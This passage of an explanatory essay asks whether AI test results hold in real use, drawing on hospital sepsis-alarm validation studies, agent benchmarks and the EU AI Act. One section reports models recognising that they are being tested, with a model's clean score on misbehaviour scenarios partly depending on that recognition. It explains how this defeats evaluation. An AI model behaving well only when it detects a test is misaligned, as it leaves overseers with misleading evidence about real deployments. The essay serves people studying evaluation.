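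For the hospital, this means that a test result applies only to the trained version of the model that was tested. If the vendor retrains the model and reports the same benchmark scores, the new version may still treat half-finished tables differently. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests of the behaviour that matters, and describe three kinds. The hospital could compare results for different groups of patients, use letters from a clinic the model has never seen, or change one detail in a letter, such as the patient's sex, and check that the summary changes only where it should.

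### A sepsis alarm in several hospitals

Hospitals have already run into these problems with a much simpler system. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported that the model scored 76 to 83 per cent on a measure of how well it ranks patients with sepsis above those without it. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

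Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, where it scored 63 per cent. It raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays but still missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. Only 7 per cent of all sepsis patients were identified by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside studies of the same model with scores from 47 to 83 per cent, so in at least one place it did worse than guessing.

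Epic then built a second version, which each health system can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its performance across 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the systems, the researchers found the alarm threshold at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each one.

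| Health system | Ranking score | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Patients with sepsis after this exclusion | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 85% | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The fourth column leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count by then, because the model can't score them reliably. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases.

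A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. But the new version beat the old one in all four systems, so a hospital could have relied on another's results to choose between the two versions, though not to set its alarm threshold.

Part of the variation is predictable. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, yet a smaller share of its alarms were right, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth and more of the patients there could only set off false alarms. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can adjust for this with a standard formula. Wong and colleagues think the model ranked patients less well in Michigan and Oregon partly because patients at those large specialist centres have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict.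 If that is right, a hospital could partly predict the model's performance from its own mix of patients, and the results from the four health systems would be worth pooling after adjusting for that mix. Wong and colleagues still advise every hospital to test the model locally.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

The first model's score fell partly because it was used at another hospital and partly because the researchers in Michigan used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the start of the illness from the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said that Epic's approach amounted to predicting sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He said the definition wasn't clinically useful, but didn't accuse Epic of getting its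 analysis wrong.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people use it to judge. It has external validity if its result holds outside the conditions of the test. Epic's evaluation had problems with both, and they need different remedies. Testing in another hundred hospitals would have shown whether the score held elsewhere. But if all of them had used the billing definition, their results might have agreed closely and still shown only how well the model followed doctors' suspicions. Pooling those results would have made the estimate more precise without showing how well the model detected the sepsis that doctors miss.

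The newer study has a milder version of the same problem. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt a doctor to order them. The alarm could then look correct partly because it led to the orders that define a case. Because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model came into use, Wong and colleagues think the effect was small.

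A model's score also depends on what the researchers count. At Emory, the ranking score was 90 per cent when they counted each hospital visit once, and 76 per cent when they counted every prediction made during a visit. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second is nearer to what a nurse experiences with an alarm that recalculates every 15 minutes.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in what they claimed to measure, in their tasks, and in their scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a benchmark called "medical safety" might consist of exam questions about drug interactions. A high score would show that a model knows the interactions when asked, but a hospital needs to know whether the model notices one in a letter about something else.

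### Language models and agents since 2025

Modern systems often work as agents, which take many steps and use outside tools, so a test can differ from real use in more ways. *OmniStepBench* (2026) compared 42 models on several kinds of work and found that their ranking depended on the kind of work. The models with the best accuracy for their cost were different for text and for tasks with images. Results transferred less well here than in the sepsis study, where at least the order of the two versions held everywhere.

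Most tests of agents also give them tidy instructions and a known set of tools. *AgentGym2* (2026) instead gave 15 models incomplete or noisy information and made them discover some of the tools. Even the strongest models tested, including GPT-5, struggled. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores matter less than the finding that tidy tests understate how hard real work is.

Tests can also underestimate what agents can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests by Folkerts and colleagues, in which agents kept improving as they were allowed to generate more text, up to 50 million tokens. Each tenfold increase in the allowance added a similar amount to the score, so a test with a small allowance would underestimate what the same agent could do for a determined user. The paper recommends reading the record of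 each attempt as well as its final score. If every agent fails a shopping task because of the same pop-up window, for example, the score is weak evidence of how they would do on a website without one.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies that extended one benchmark for industrial agents. They argue that no single benchmark covers more than four or five of the aspects of real use that matter. To measure transfer directly, they recommend judging agents by predictive validity instead of an average score. Predictive validity is the correlation between how set-ups rank on the tasks used to choose them and how they rank on new tasks. If four agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the original tasks and 2, 1, 3, 4 on new ones, the correlation is 0.8. If the order reverses, it is −1.

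This is a good way to check whether a test helps people choose between agents. It doesn't help them decide whether to use any of the agents, because all four could keep the same ranking while making ten times as many errors on the ward as in the test. To decide that, the hospital needs predicted failure rates it can compare with the actual ones, which is why the accuracy of the probabilities mattered so much in the work on general ability scales.

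### When the model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving depended partly on detecting that they were tests. The later Claude Sonnet 5's outputs refer to being in a test even more often, though the effects have been modest so far.

An evaluation can provide much less evidence about real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model has no failures in 200 trials, but it recognised the test in 160 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they limit the failure rate to about 7 per cent instead of 1.5. If the model recognised the test in every trial, the results would set no limit on the failure rate in real use.

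Partial pooling doesn't protect against this, because it estimates how much contexts differ by comparing test results only with each other. If the model recognises all 20 sets of tests, their results will look alike, and the method will estimate that the contexts differ little, when the results are alike because they all come from tests. Detecting the problem requires comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

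For summaries, the hospital can come close to making that comparison by running the model silently on the day's real letters and having staff check the results without acting on them. The four health systems in the sepsis study did something similar with the old model, which kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over. Because the letters would be the same as in real use, the model would have little to distinguish the test from real use. This doesn't work as well for an agent that orders drugs or changes records, because somebody has to fake the consequences of its actions, and a fake pharmacy system may be easy to spot.

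### Duties on models and duties on uses

Regulators also have to decide whether to judge a model once or each use separately, and the European Union's AI Act does some of both. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to businesses that build on them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

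Other duties depend on what a system is for. A system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, must pass tests against measures and thresholds that its provider chose in advance to suit that purpose. Its data must reflect the setting where people will use it, and the provider must keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as many medical devices.

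The computation threshold relies on a rough general theory that the amount of training predicts how dangerous a model could be, however it is used. This is a sensible basis for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but not for predicting how well a model will write discharge letters. The high-risk duties are closer to the domain-specific view, though they still treat each purpose as a single domain. Epic's alarm had the same purpose in all four health systems, but no single alarm threshold would have suited them all. A provider could meet its duties using data from several hospitals, and the next hospital would still have a good deal to check.

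The two sets of duties also complement each other. The provider can examine its model for dangerous tendencies that appear once in a million conversations, which a hospital can't do, but the provider can't know that one of the hospital's wards lists discontinued drugs first.

### What each evaluator would do

An evaluator who expects general laws would test many models in a few contexts that are as different as possible, because a law that holds in those contexts is more likely to hold in the ones between them. For a hospital ward, for example, the evaluator would report a predicted error rate, the conditions under which it should hold, and the result that would prove it wrong. After deployment, the evaluator would compare the prediction with the ward's actual error rate, and would start again if the vendor changed the training data or the type of model, because the constants in such laws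 tend to change when either does.

Someone who thinks behaviour follows from character would look for the same disposition in unrelated settings, for example whether the model admits uncertainty about code, law and a patient's allergies. They would pool those results but report them separately from measures of skill. They would spend much of their effort on making the tests hard to recognise, because if a model puts on an act during testing, its results don't show how it will behave elsewhere. They would repeat the tests after any further training, however narrow, since training on insecure code has changed how a model behaved in unrelated conversations.

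A defender of domain-specific theories would test the exact version of the model that the hospital will use, on the hospital's own letters, with extra samples of the kinds of letter most likely to cause trouble. The report would list the number of trials for each ward and kind of letter, leaving untested ones blank. The defender would use partial pooling later, once there were enough failures to show which wards resemble each other. A new record system, a new group of patients or an update from the vendor would be a reason to repeat the tests.

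Worden doubts that tests of a neural network support any conclusion about untested cases, so he would direct most of the effort to enclosing the network in conventional software that can veto its outputs. People could then show that the whole system is safe whatever the network does. He compares such a system to a steam locomotive, whose engineers don't have to consider what it would do in a field or on a beach because it runs on rails. The hospital could, for instance, let the model add warnings to a prescription but never remove the pharmacist's check, and then test the software that enforces this rule. That wouldn't make the summaries more accurate, but it would limit the harm from some of their errors. Evaluators with any of the other views could adopt this approach too.

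Whichever view they hold, evaluators would have to keep checking after deployment, with samples large enough to detect a change. Suppose a model's summaries on a hospital ward have had an error rate of 1 per cent, and a pharmacist checks ten a day. Six or more errors in 20 working days would be a strong warning that the rate had risen, because that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time at the old rate. But even if the rate had tripled, the pharmacist would find six or more errors only a little over half the time, so finding fewer wouldn't show that the rate had stayed the same.
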